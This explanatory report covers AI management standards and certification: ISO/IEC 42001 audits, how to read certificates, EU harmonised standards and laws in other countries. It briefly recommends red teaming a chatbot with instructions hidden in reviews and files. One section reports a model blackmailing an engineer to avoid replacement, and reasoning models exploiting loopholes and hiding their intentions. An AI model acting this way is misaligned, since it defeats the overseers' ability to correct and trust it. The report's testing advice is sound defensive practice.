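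A good first step is to enforce important limits outside the model, as with the laser scanner on the warehouse robot. For example, the shop's refund software can reject anything above 50 dollars, so that the chatbot cannot pay a larger refund even if it promises one. If the shop only wrote "never refund more than 50 dollars" in the chatbot's instructions, a clever customer might get the chatbot to ignore them.

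The shop can also use the distinction between benchmarking and red teaming without waiting for TS 42119-8. For the benchmark, suppose the shop writes 500 typical questions with correct answers, and the chatbot gets 10 wrong. The measured error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 3.7%. At 10,000 questions a month, that means 100 to 370 wrong answers. The shop should check what the 10 wrong answers were about, since a wrong delivery date matters less than a wrong statement about a customer's legal rights.

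For the red teaming, a few employees could spend two days trying to get the chatbot to reveal other customers' addresses, give away goods or write offensive replies. They should also hide instructions in product reviews and uploaded files, because the chatbot may treat those as commands. Each successful attack gives the shop something to fix, but the number of successes is not an error rate.

After every model update, the shop should repeat both and compare the answers one by one, because the new version might get a different 10 of the 500 questions wrong and the total would stay the same.

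The supplier has to provide the rest. These questions should go into the negotiations before the shop signs a contract:

| Question for the supplier | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which version will our customers use, and for how long? | An exact version name, a date until which it stays available, and notice before any change |
| How did you test it? | The number and kind of prompts, the attempts per attack, and the failures as well as the successes |
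| Has the model reached any threshold in your safety framework? | The dangerous capabilities tested, the results, and the safeguards now in place |
| Who deals with malicious users? | What the supplier blocks, and what the shop has to detect itself |
| What happens to our customers' messages? | Who can read them, how long the supplier keeps them, and whether it trains on them |
| How do we report a dangerous answer? | A named contact, a response time, and a promise to pass on warnings from other customers |

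Some suppliers have already published part of this. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) analyses 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026 under a new version of the Hiroshima reporting framework. The new version combines tick-boxes with written descriptions, so the shop can compare suppliers more easily. OpenAI has also explained how its safety work fits the EU's code of practice, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

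A small shop has little power to make a large supplier answer its questions. If the shop cannot find out which version of the model it is using or when that will change, it can limit what the chatbot does, for example by having it only find the right page of the refund policy and show the text unaltered.

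## Audits, certificates and what they show

A model supplier may answer the online shop's questions about safety by sending it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covers how the supplier manages its AI work, not the model's answers. Its usefulness to the shop depends on who audited the supplier, what they examined and which parts of the business they left out.

### Three ways to claim conformity

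郡司 (2026), in *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要*, describes three ways for a company to show that it meets a standard:

1. *Self-declaration.* The company checks its own work and states that it conforms. This is cheap and may be perfectly honest, but customers have only the company's word for it unless they also see the evidence.
2. *An audit by a customer.* The customer, or an expert it hires, examines the supplier and can ask about whatever worries it most. But a supplier with 2,000 customers will hardly let each of them in, and a small shop cannot insist.
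3. *Certification.* An independent body audits the company and issues a certificate that the company can show to all its customers.

Certifiers can also be careless, so *accreditation bodies* check whether they are competent and impartial. Accreditation is voluntary, and some certifiers issue certificates without it. According to IPA's *「AI 時代のルール（法・標準）とソフトウェアエンジニアリングに関する共同調査研究」別冊 3*, the testing company SGS began selling private certification while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a final draft.

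### Who checks the certifiers in Japan

Japan's accreditation body for AI management systems is ISMS-AC, which has long done the same job for information security. It follows ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. It checks certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, and the certifiers check their clients against ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 on 7 July 2025, and ISMS-AC opened its accreditation scheme the next day, according to ISMS-AC's timeline (2026). ISMS-AC granted the first two accreditations on 14 January 2026. JIPDEC's *ISMS-ACが国内の認証機関に対して初の AIMS認定* (2026) identifies the certifiers as SGS Japan and TÜV Rheinland Japan.

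ISMS-AC accredits 27 certifiers for ISO/IEC 27001, but even a well-known certifier was not necessarily accredited for AI. JQA, a large certifier, had started offering AI management audits by early 2026 but was not one of the first two accredited for them. That is not necessarily a bad sign, because an accreditation body usually wants to watch a new certifier conduct a real audit before accrediting it. Buyers should still check the accreditation body's own list for the exact standard.

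Accreditation bodies also assess one another so that a certificate from one country counts in others. Japan has had such an agreement for ISO/IEC 27001 since 2018. Asia-Pacific accreditation bodies decided in July 2024 to add ISO/IEC 42001 to their agreement, but Japan's ISMS-AC was still preparing to sign in June 2026.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules about AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, sets out the requirements of both. The main ones on competence are:

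| Who | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Each auditor | University-level education or training; four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection; one year with AI systems; 24 hours of audit training; ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years |
| Lead auditor | An active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, with supervision by an experienced AI management auditor |
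| The team as a whole | Knowledge of all 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, of the client's kind of AI and of its industry; the ability to trace a serious incident back to a weakness in the management system |

One year of working with AI systems is not much experience for an auditor. Someone who spent that year on fraud detection would struggle to judge whether a laboratory had properly tested its models' ability to help people make biological weapons. The audit team can bring in a technical expert to advise the auditors, but the expert cannot act as an auditor.

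ISO/IEC 42006 normally expects the person who supervises a future lead auditor to have experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, experience of three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead. This concession was hard to avoid because few people had audited AI management systems when the standard came out. Some early certificates therefore rest mainly on experience of information security.

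Certifiers must also be independent of their clients. They cannot advise a client on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits. An auditor may point out that a control could be better but may not recommend a particular solution. Someone who has advised a client normally has to wait two years before auditing it. The people who did the audit cannot decide on the certificate.

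The client chooses and pays the certifier and can later switch to another, so a certifier that finds too many faults may lose business.

### From application to renewal

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot applies for certification. The certifier first calculates the required audit time using a method in an annex to ISO/IEC 42006. The certifier can divide this time among several auditors but cannot reduce the total, which makes it harder to win clients by offering a suspiciously quick audit.

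Before the audit, the company has to say whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit properly without this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

1. *Document review (stage 1).* The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, the document in which the company justifies its choice of controls. They then report in writing on whether the company is ready. If the robot maker has never done an impact assessment, it would do better to postpone the next stage.
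2. *On-site audit (stage 2).* The auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records. Their main task is to find out whether the company does what its documents describe. They might pick three software releases and ask for the risk assessment, test results and approval for each.
3. *Findings.* The auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a *nonconformity*, with the evidence. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works at all. One missing signature would probably be minor, but if two of the three releases had no risk assessment, that could well be major.
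4. *Decision.* The company has to find the cause of each nonconformity. The certifier must verify that the company has corrected the major ones, but for minor ones an acceptable plan is enough. If it cannot verify a major correction within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage.
5. *Surveillance.* The auditors return at least once in each calendar year between full audits, and within 12 months of the decision the first time. They look at past nonconformities, complaints and changes, but don't have to examine the whole system.
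6. *Renewal.* A full audit takes place in the third year, before the certificate expires. If the company misses the date, it has six months to finish the work before it has to repeat at least stage 2.

Auditors check only a sample of a company's work, so they can miss problems. Suppose the company released 12 versions of its detector in a year and skipped the risk assessment for two of them. Auditors who pick three versions at random will miss both of those two 55% of the time.

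Customers may not hear about the failures that auditors find. The certifier has to keep what it learns confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or the law requires it. If auditors find an immediate danger, they must tell the client and, if possible, the certifier, which may stop the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require them to warn the public. A buyer who wants to know what went wrong therefore has to ask the supplier for the audit report.

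Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with how often AI systems can change. If the robot maker retrains its network every month, it may release a dozen versions between two audits. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) has asked whether one-off assessment still works for services that keep changing, and is studying alternatives with Japan's accreditation bodies.

### How to read a certificate

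A certificate is usually a page or two long. The *Certificate of Registration* (2025) that the certifier A-LIGN issued to the software company Automation Anywhere contains several of the usual entries.

| Entry | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and edition | Whether it is ISO/IEC 42001 and not a security standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
| Dates | Whether the certificate is still valid | 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 |
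| Statement of applicability | Whether the supplier will share this exact version | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 |
| Scope | Whether it includes the product and the work that matter to the buyer | See below |
| Sites | Whether the team that builds the product works at one of them | See below |
| Certifier and accreditation mark | Whether the certifier has accreditation for this standard | A-LIGN |

The version of the statement of applicability listed on a certificate identifies the controls that the auditors checked. If a company adds a new kind of product and revises its controls, the old certificate doesn't show that anyone has audited the revised controls. The accreditation mark is optional, so a certifier may be accredited even if the certificate lacks the mark. A buyer can look up the certifier to check.

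The most important part of a certificate is its scope. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2024) certified Google under ISO 9001, the quality management standard, but only for enterprise customers and two product areas, Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace. Separate extracts list the products and locations. The scope therefore excludes services for private individuals, Google's search engine, and any research on new models that is not part of those two product areas. Somebody who saw only "Google LLC" and "ISO 9001" could easily assume that the certificate covered all of these. Scope statements work the same way under ISO/IEC 42001.

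Certificates held by the same company can also differ in scope. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified under the AI standard, but the product areas on Google's ISO 9001 certificate don't include the Gemini app. The ISO/IEC 42001 list consists of products, so a buyer who cares about how Google trains its models should check whether that certificate also covers training.

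Certifiers limit what they promise. A later Google certificate, EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate*, states that it is not meant to give "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must also state that it does not authorise product labelling, so the robot maker cannot print "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its robots.

### Who has a certificate

Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Anthropic (2025) names the certifier as Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, and describes the result as independent validation of its framework for managing risk. The audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so the auditors did not have to meet its requirements. Neither the announcement, which refers only to "our AI management system", nor Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry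 Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) states the certificate's scope. Buyers can get the certificate itself from the company's online trust centre.

Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes models from OpenAI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists security and privacy audits for its own products, including ISO/IEC 27001, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

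A customer can use an OpenAI model through a Microsoft service that has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or buy access from OpenAI, which lists no such certificate. The underlying model can be the same in both cases. The certificate gives the customer some information about how Microsoft manages the service, such as how it handles complaints, but it does not change the model.

In January 2026, IPA put the number of certified companies at about 40. The true total is probably higher, because certifiers have to confirm a client's status to anyone who asks but don't have to publish a list. At the end of March 2026, 8,470 organisations held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates under Japan's scheme alone, up from 144 after the scheme's first year and 1,583 after its fourth. In Japan, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can be a condition for bidding on contracts. If buyers start to treat ISO/IEC 42001 the same way,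 the number of certified companies could rise quickly whether or not the standard makes AI safer.

Independent figures on cost are scarce because most published prices come from companies that sell audits or advice, but a rough estimate is possible. For older management standards, a surveillance audit usually takes about a third as long as the first audit. If the robot maker's first audit takes nine days, two surveillance audits add six, for a total of 15. At an invented price of $2,000 a day, the first certificate would cost about $30,000. The company's own staff time is extra and may well cost more than the audits.

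Automation Anywhere received its certificate about four and a half months after its statement of applicability. The whole process must have taken longer, because the company had to assess its risks before it could choose its controls.

### Certifying the AI system itself

The draft standard ISO/IEC 42007 covers certifying both AI systems and the organisations behind them. The public could comment on the draft until 3 November 2026 (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). The standard is for people who design certification schemes, such as regulators and industry associations. A scheme sets out what to assess, which requirements apply and how to check them.

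An early version, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), lists 25 properties that a scheme could cover, from accuracy to verifiability. Schemes were not expected to use them all. The document also notes that a property would probably have to be dropped if nobody could turn it into a requirement that an assessor can check. It might be hard to write such a requirement for "trustworthiness".

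A scheme could require the warehouse robot's person detector to miss fewer than 1% of people under each kind of lighting. An independent laboratory would run the tests and repeat them after every retraining. A buyer would learn far more about the detector from these tests than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The early draft also proposed "joint certification", which assesses both the AI system and the company's management system. Supporters saw this as the strongest basis for trust. Some experts objected that many product certification schemes already check the management system, so the new name would only cause confusion. Others did not want to rely on management systems at all, because companies set their own objectives.

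The last objection is sound, but the management system still matters. A laboratory tests one version of a detector, and someone at the company has to make sure the next version is tested too. A joint scheme would be useful if a good management audit could never make up for a failed product test.

ISO/IEC 42007 will not create such a scheme by itself. The early draft contained only guidance, and IPA thinks assessors are unlikely to use the finished document directly. Somebody still has to do the hard part, which is writing the tests and limits for each kind of system.

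### Does certification change anything?

There is hardly any direct evidence on ISO/IEC 42001, which is only three years old. The best available evidence comes from older management standards. The main problem with it is that well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. If so, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would make the certificate look effective even if it changed nothing.

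One of the most relevant studies, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024) by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, examines OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001. It combines records from large certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others, and certification then reduced their injuries and illnesses by a further 20% or so.

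ISO 9001 has also been linked to better business results. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury costs did not clearly fall, so a better-managed company is not necessarily safer in every way.

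ISO 14001, on environmental management, is probably the closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 because it also lets a company set its own targets. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a study of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining the standard improved their compliance with environmental law. But *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that, among certified facilities, those that applied the standard thoroughly had better environmental results than those that applied it poorly.

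Customers may be able to influence how seriously a supplier takes a standard. Christmann and Taylor surveyed 172 certified firms in China for *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006) and found that firms took the ISO 9000 quality standards more seriously when their customers cared about quality, monitored the firms and were likely to punish failures. If the same is true of AI, a buyer who asks to see the risk criteria and the last audit report gives the supplier a reason to take the standard seriously, even if the answers are disappointing.

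Although ISO/IEC 27001 is a similar standard, research on it is of limited help. Much of it measures profits, sales or share prices, which are weak evidence of whether certified companies suffer fewer break-ins.

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

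The parallel with the Gujarat auditors is imperfect, because they measured smoke and waste water against a legal limit, and ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers already get some oversight through accreditation. But the certifiers have the same financial incentive as the Gujarat auditors had before the experiment, so paying them from a shared fund would be worth trying.

ISO/IEC 42001 seems likely to produce a modest improvement on average, mostly at companies that take it seriously. The results probably apply best to routine matters, such as keeping records or responding to complaints, where AI companies resemble other companies. They apply least to severe and rare harms. A factory can count its injuries every month to see whether its safety measures work, but a developer cannot learn the same way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

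### Certified companies, misbehaving models

In May 2025, four months after its certification, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4. In one fictional scenario, the model worked as a company's assistant and read emails showing that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new model shared its values. The testers had deliberately left it few other options.

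In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. They succeeded in a few cases.

Similar problems occur at companies that don't list the certificate. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, which presents the company's security certificates, also links to research in which advanced reasoning models exploited loopholes when they had the chance. When the researchers penalised the models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models hid their intentions.

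These cases show that a company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its model behaves badly in tests or helps criminals, because the standard sets no limit on either. They are not evidence that the auditors made a mistake or that certified companies are more dangerous than others. Anthropic itself tested for the blackmail and published what it found, so a company that tested less would have seemed safer. There is also no way to know what the model would have done if the company had never sought a certificate.

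ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to be able to trace serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed, and surveillance visits must cover complaints and changes. A buyer could ask Anthropic whether its auditors examined the 2025 attacks, what they concluded and what the company changed in response. The answers would be better evidence than the certificate, but the company does not have to publish the audit report that would contain them.

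## How laws outside Japan refer to the standards

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no legal force by itself, but a legislature can attach legal consequences to following a standard. Japan's approach is one of the mildest, because its AI Act leads only to a voluntary guideline that names ISO/IEC 42001 as an example. Laws elsewhere use standards in four main ways:

| Use of the standard | Current case | What a company gains by following one | Status |
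|---|---|---|---|
| Naming it as an example | Montana's Right to Compute Act | Some evidence that its risk policy is reasonable | In force since 2025 |
| Asking companies to disclose their use of standards | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Something to report | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Treating conformity as part of a defence | Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | A possible defence if the state sues | In force since 1 January 2026 |
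| Presuming legal compliance | The EU's AI Act | Authorities start from the assumption that it complies | One standard since 14 October 2026; the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |

### American state laws

Montana's law requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power station, to have a risk management policy. When writing it, they must consider the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. The duty is light, because a company can consider a standard and still reject much of it.

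California's law covers "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes, among other things, how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

The law does not name a standard or require a certificate, so a developer could comply with a short, weak description. But the developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that falsely claims in its framework to use ISO/IEC 42001 therefore takes a legal risk, whereas in Japan the same claim would be hard to disprove.

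Texas law forbids a short list of intentional abuses, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, though a company could argue that the standard qualifies. The defence will probably matter little for accidents, because most of the prohibitions apply only to intentional acts.

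Colorado's 2024 AI Act named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as benchmarks for risk management. It also offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and corrected violations they had found themselves. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 amid a dispute over rewriting it. Developers should check the current text before relying on these provisions.

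An older law in Ohio offers a stronger defence. Since 2018, a company that suffers a data breach has been able to defend itself against certain lawsuits by showing that it reasonably followed a recognised security framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Customers can still sue, but the law gives companies a reason to do the security work before a breach. A similar law for AI would need a standard with more requirements for the product than ISO/IEC 42001 has.

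### How the EU's presumption works

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into things an engineer can do. A standard becomes harmonised in four steps:

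1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write it.
2. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text, and national members comment and vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it passes.

Only the fourth step creates the presumption of conformity. Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications. The first follows a cited standard on logging, so an inspector starts by assuming that its logs meet the Act's requirements. The second designs its own logs, which is legal, but it has to show that they meet those requirements. The first company's advantage is limited to the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on logging doesn't help it with biased training data.

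The benefit is larger for products covered by certain EU laws, which let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards assess its own product instead of paying an outside body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A single missing standard could therefore force the manufacturer to pay for an outside assessment.

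### Why the Commission did not simply use ISO/IEC 42001

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the future AI Act, although ISO/IEC 42001 was months from publication. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research centre, published a brief describing the characteristics it expected of the European standards.

The main difficulty is that ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations, while the AI Act's central requirements apply to each high-risk system. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, which a regulator could hardly allow under an Act meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 17 of the Act also requires a quality management system with procedures for dealing with regulators and reporting serious incidents to them, but an international standard has to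 be usable where there is no European authority.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that regional standards should be identical to ISO/IEC ones wherever possible, because overlapping requirements that differ slightly make it more expensive to sell across borders. The cost is real, especially for a small exporter that has just paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But ICC also concedes that standards often grow out of the needs of technology developers and users, "not from regulatory needs", which is a good reason for a regulator to ask for its own text. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can at least reuse its document control, internal audits and training records.

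### A European adoption is not a harmonised standard

The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, has the same text as the original. National standards bodies from Austria to the United Kingdom had until September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Its adoption does not create a presumption that a supplier who conforms to it complies with the AI Act. However, a supplier can now truthfully advertise conformity to "the European standard for AI management", which a buyer might easily take to mean that the supplier complies with the Act.

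The "EN" prefix means only that the European bodies have adopted a document. A harmonised standard normally has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. The table of contents in ISO/IEC's European edition lists no such annex. This suggests that the standard is not harmonised, but the Official Journal is the definitive source on whether it is.

The Act's first harmonised standard is a different document, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. CEN and CENELEC were already calling the standard harmonised on 30 July, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), but a company that relied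 on this in August would have done so before the citation took effect.

EN 18286 is aimed at Article 17, and its legal effect is slightly unclear. In its request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which deal with the AI system itself. But when EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, they also referred to a presumption for the part that contains Article 17. Either way, a company that follows EN 18286 still has to show that its system meets Articles 9 to 15.

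### The drafts and the postponement

The other main standards were still drafts in the latest records:

| Subject | Document | Main article | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Sent out for comment and vote, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Sent out for comment and vote, 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
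| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Sent out for comment and vote, 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |

The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is probably the most important, because the other requirements depend on knowing what could go wrong. Catalogue entries for the other two drafts show that CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* reached the enquiry stage more than 15 months after its target date, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* more than eight months after. Europe is also adopting ISO/IEC 24970, the international text on logging, so a developer will have to check which logging standard the Commission cites.

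CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Under an exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft approved at enquiry can skip the usual vote on the final text, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This could save months, but the standard may be published with a mistake that a national body spotted during the enquiry.

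The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons included late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

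Both dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so if a standard is late again, companies will have to prove compliance in another way. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on schedule and the Commission again takes about three months to cite it, companies will have it around the start of September 2027, three months before the December deadline. That is enough time to retrain staff, but it may not be enough to redesign how a product stores its logs. A developer would do better to build to the draft now and check for differences when the final standard is published.

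The postponement also creates a loophole. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore rush an unfinished hiring system onto the market in November 2027, although significantly improving the design later would bring in all the duties at once. Suppliers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

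Some delay was reasonable, because companies, especially small ones, would otherwise have had to guess what the requirements meant. But job applicants and others have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, partly because private committees missed their deadlines.

### The warehouse robot in Europe

The same amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main system. The maker of the warehouse robot will mostly deal with the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI by 2 August 2028. Until there are harmonised standards for AI in machinery, the maker can use those written for the AI Act, which carry the same presumption of conformity under the machinery rules.

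The robot's design also affects whether its AI counts as high-risk. A neural network that stops the robot is clearly a safety component, which is one of the conditions. The legislators excluded AI used solely for convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger somebody. A network that only slows the robot down early may not qualify for this exclusion, because in the trials described earlier, a missed person led to a hard stop and falling boxes. The maker should keep the tests of its safety bars, because they would help show that a failure of the network no longer endangers anyone.

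### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission has cited no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). For now, a code of practice takes the place of a standard. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

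The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and covers several dangers for which ISO and IEC have no specific requirements, including loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers must set their own risk thresholds, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but they must also justify them and report to the EU's AI Office.

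Commitment 8 of the code covers who within the company is responsible for these risks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a company might assign oversight to a board committee, ownership to the head of model development, support and monitoring to a risk team, and assurance to internal auditors. The code also requires developers to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assign responsibilities, but it is much less specific about how to divide them.

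Signing the code is voluntary. A developer can use it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate, but the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The difference is partly about the burden of proof. The authority starts by assuming that a company following a harmonised standard complies, whereas a company following the code still has to show that it does, though it has an accepted way to do so. A developer that refuses to sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The code has already been useful because it exists and was written for the models it covers.

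### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a few months after Japan's AI Act. Its treatment of standards looks similar in some respects. The science minister can set AI standards and recommend them to companies, and the government supports voluntary testing and certification.

But South Korea combines this encouragement with binding duties. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Public bodies that buy "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medicine or lending, must also give priority consideration to certified products. This puts suppliers without a certificate at a legal disadvantage, so they face more pressure than under Japan's guideline.

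The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, the chance of a government contract will be a stronger reason to seek certification than the risk of a fine.

China sometimes makes the standard itself compulsory. Since September 2025, companies there have had to follow a national standard on how to label AI-generated content. Companies therefore know what to do, but they cannot choose a better method unless the government revises the standard.

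### The World Trade Organization rule

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade is meant to limit differences between countries' technical requirements, which might force a robot maker to build a different robot for each market. Article 2.4 requires a government adopting a technical regulation to use the relevant international standard as a basis if one exists or is nearly finished. A regulation that follows the standard and serves an accepted purpose, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

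Under the agreement, a government can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.

In the best-known case, the EU allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard allowed other species under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained and won in 2002. The judges ruled that Peru had to show that the standard was effective and appropriate for the EU's aims, and found that it had done so. They also ruled that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts.

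A country challenging the EU over ISO/IEC 42001 would have a harder case. The EU could answer that the standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, so it is an ineffective way to protect people from discrimination or injury. It could add that harmonised standards are voluntary, so the rule for compulsory regulations does not apply to them directly. The agreement's code for standards bodies contains a similar duty to build on international texts, but it allows exceptions, including where an international standard would give too little protection.

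The agreement applies to goods, such as robots, but probably not to a chatbot that a company sells as an online service. The WTO's appeal body has also lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can often block the result by appealing. The rule is therefore more useful for arguing about a draft law than for overturning an existing one. It is strongest for definitions, test methods and log formats, where a country has little reason to depart from the international standard.

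### Should private documents have legal force?

Unlike laws, most standards are not free to read, and citizens cannot vote out the people who approve them. Ten documents at the price of ISO/IEC 42005 would cost 1,810 Swiss francs. A robot maker can easily afford this, but an injured worker who wants to know what the maker should have done may not be able to.

In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for withholding them.

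The ruling concerned requests for access to documents, so someone still has to ask for a standard. It did not abolish the copyright or order the Commission to put every standard online. The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it, but not to EN ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such legal effect. In December 2024, ISO and IEC challenged a Commission decision to release some of their texts.

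Who writes the standards is a more serious problem than their price. Companies can pay experts to attend meetings for years, but few charities or trade unions can. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified came from companies or consultancies. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her inquiry also covered how inclusive the process was and how the European Commission reviews the results.

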